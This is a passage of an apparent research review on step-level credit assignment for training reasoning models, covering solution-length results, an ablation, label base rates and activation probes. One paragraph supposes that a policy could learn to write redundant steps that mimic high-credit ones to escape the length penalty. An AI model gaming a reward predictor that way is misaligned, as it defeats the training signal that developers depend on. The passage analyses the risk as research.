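The evidence that step credit shortens solutions is better. Its solutions were 18% shorter than TLMRE's for the smaller model and 41% shorter for the larger, at about the same accuracy. These figures don't isolate the effect of step credit, because the paper doesn't say whether the researchers retrained TLMRE with their own settings, and a stronger length penalty might have achieved some of the same reduction. Training with random labels in the same proportions would show how much the choice of steps contributes.

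The only ablation of the credit signal replaced unlearning with a simpler perturbation of the steps and kept the rest of the training the same. Accuracy was similar, but unlearning gave shorter solutions, which raised a combined score for accuracy and length from 0.80 to 0.90. This supports unlearning over perturbation as a source of labels, but it doesn't show how the same training would have done without step labels.

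### Why a predictor can read these labels

Using only text, the predictor had some success distinguishing high-credit from low-credit steps in held-out solutions, but Du and colleagues' models were poor at finding consequential steps in correct solutions. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the labels differ in how common they are and what they mean.

Li and colleagues' label covers 40% of steps, while only about 2% of steps are consequential. A classifier might catch 80% of the steps with a given label and correctly reject 80% of the others. If 40% of all steps have the label, about 73% of the steps it picks will have it. If only 2% do, that share falls to about 8%. Li and colleagues measured performance with balanced accuracy, which would be 80% in both cases, while Du and colleagues used measures that fall sharply when the label is rare.

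Whether a step is consequential also depends on what the policy would otherwise have written, which a reader can't learn from the text. A step can have high interventional credit even if the policy would almost always write it. Predicting credit may therefore only require distinguishing calculations and deductions from restatements and repeated checks, which a reader can often do. Khandoga and colleagues' results for calculation chains suggest that such surface differences predict much of the credit measured by masking.

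If the predictor relies on these differences, a policy could learn to write redundant steps that look like high-credit ones and so escape the length penalty. The fall in length suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale in 1,200 updates. The predictor also can't increase the reward itself, which limits what the policy can gain by misleading it.

A predictor can also use the model's internal activations. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that small probes trained on these activations can identify the sentences that resampling shows to be important, without the hundreds of rollouts per problem that resampling needs. The probes may work better than a predictor that reads only the solution, because the activations may carry information about what the model was likely to write next.
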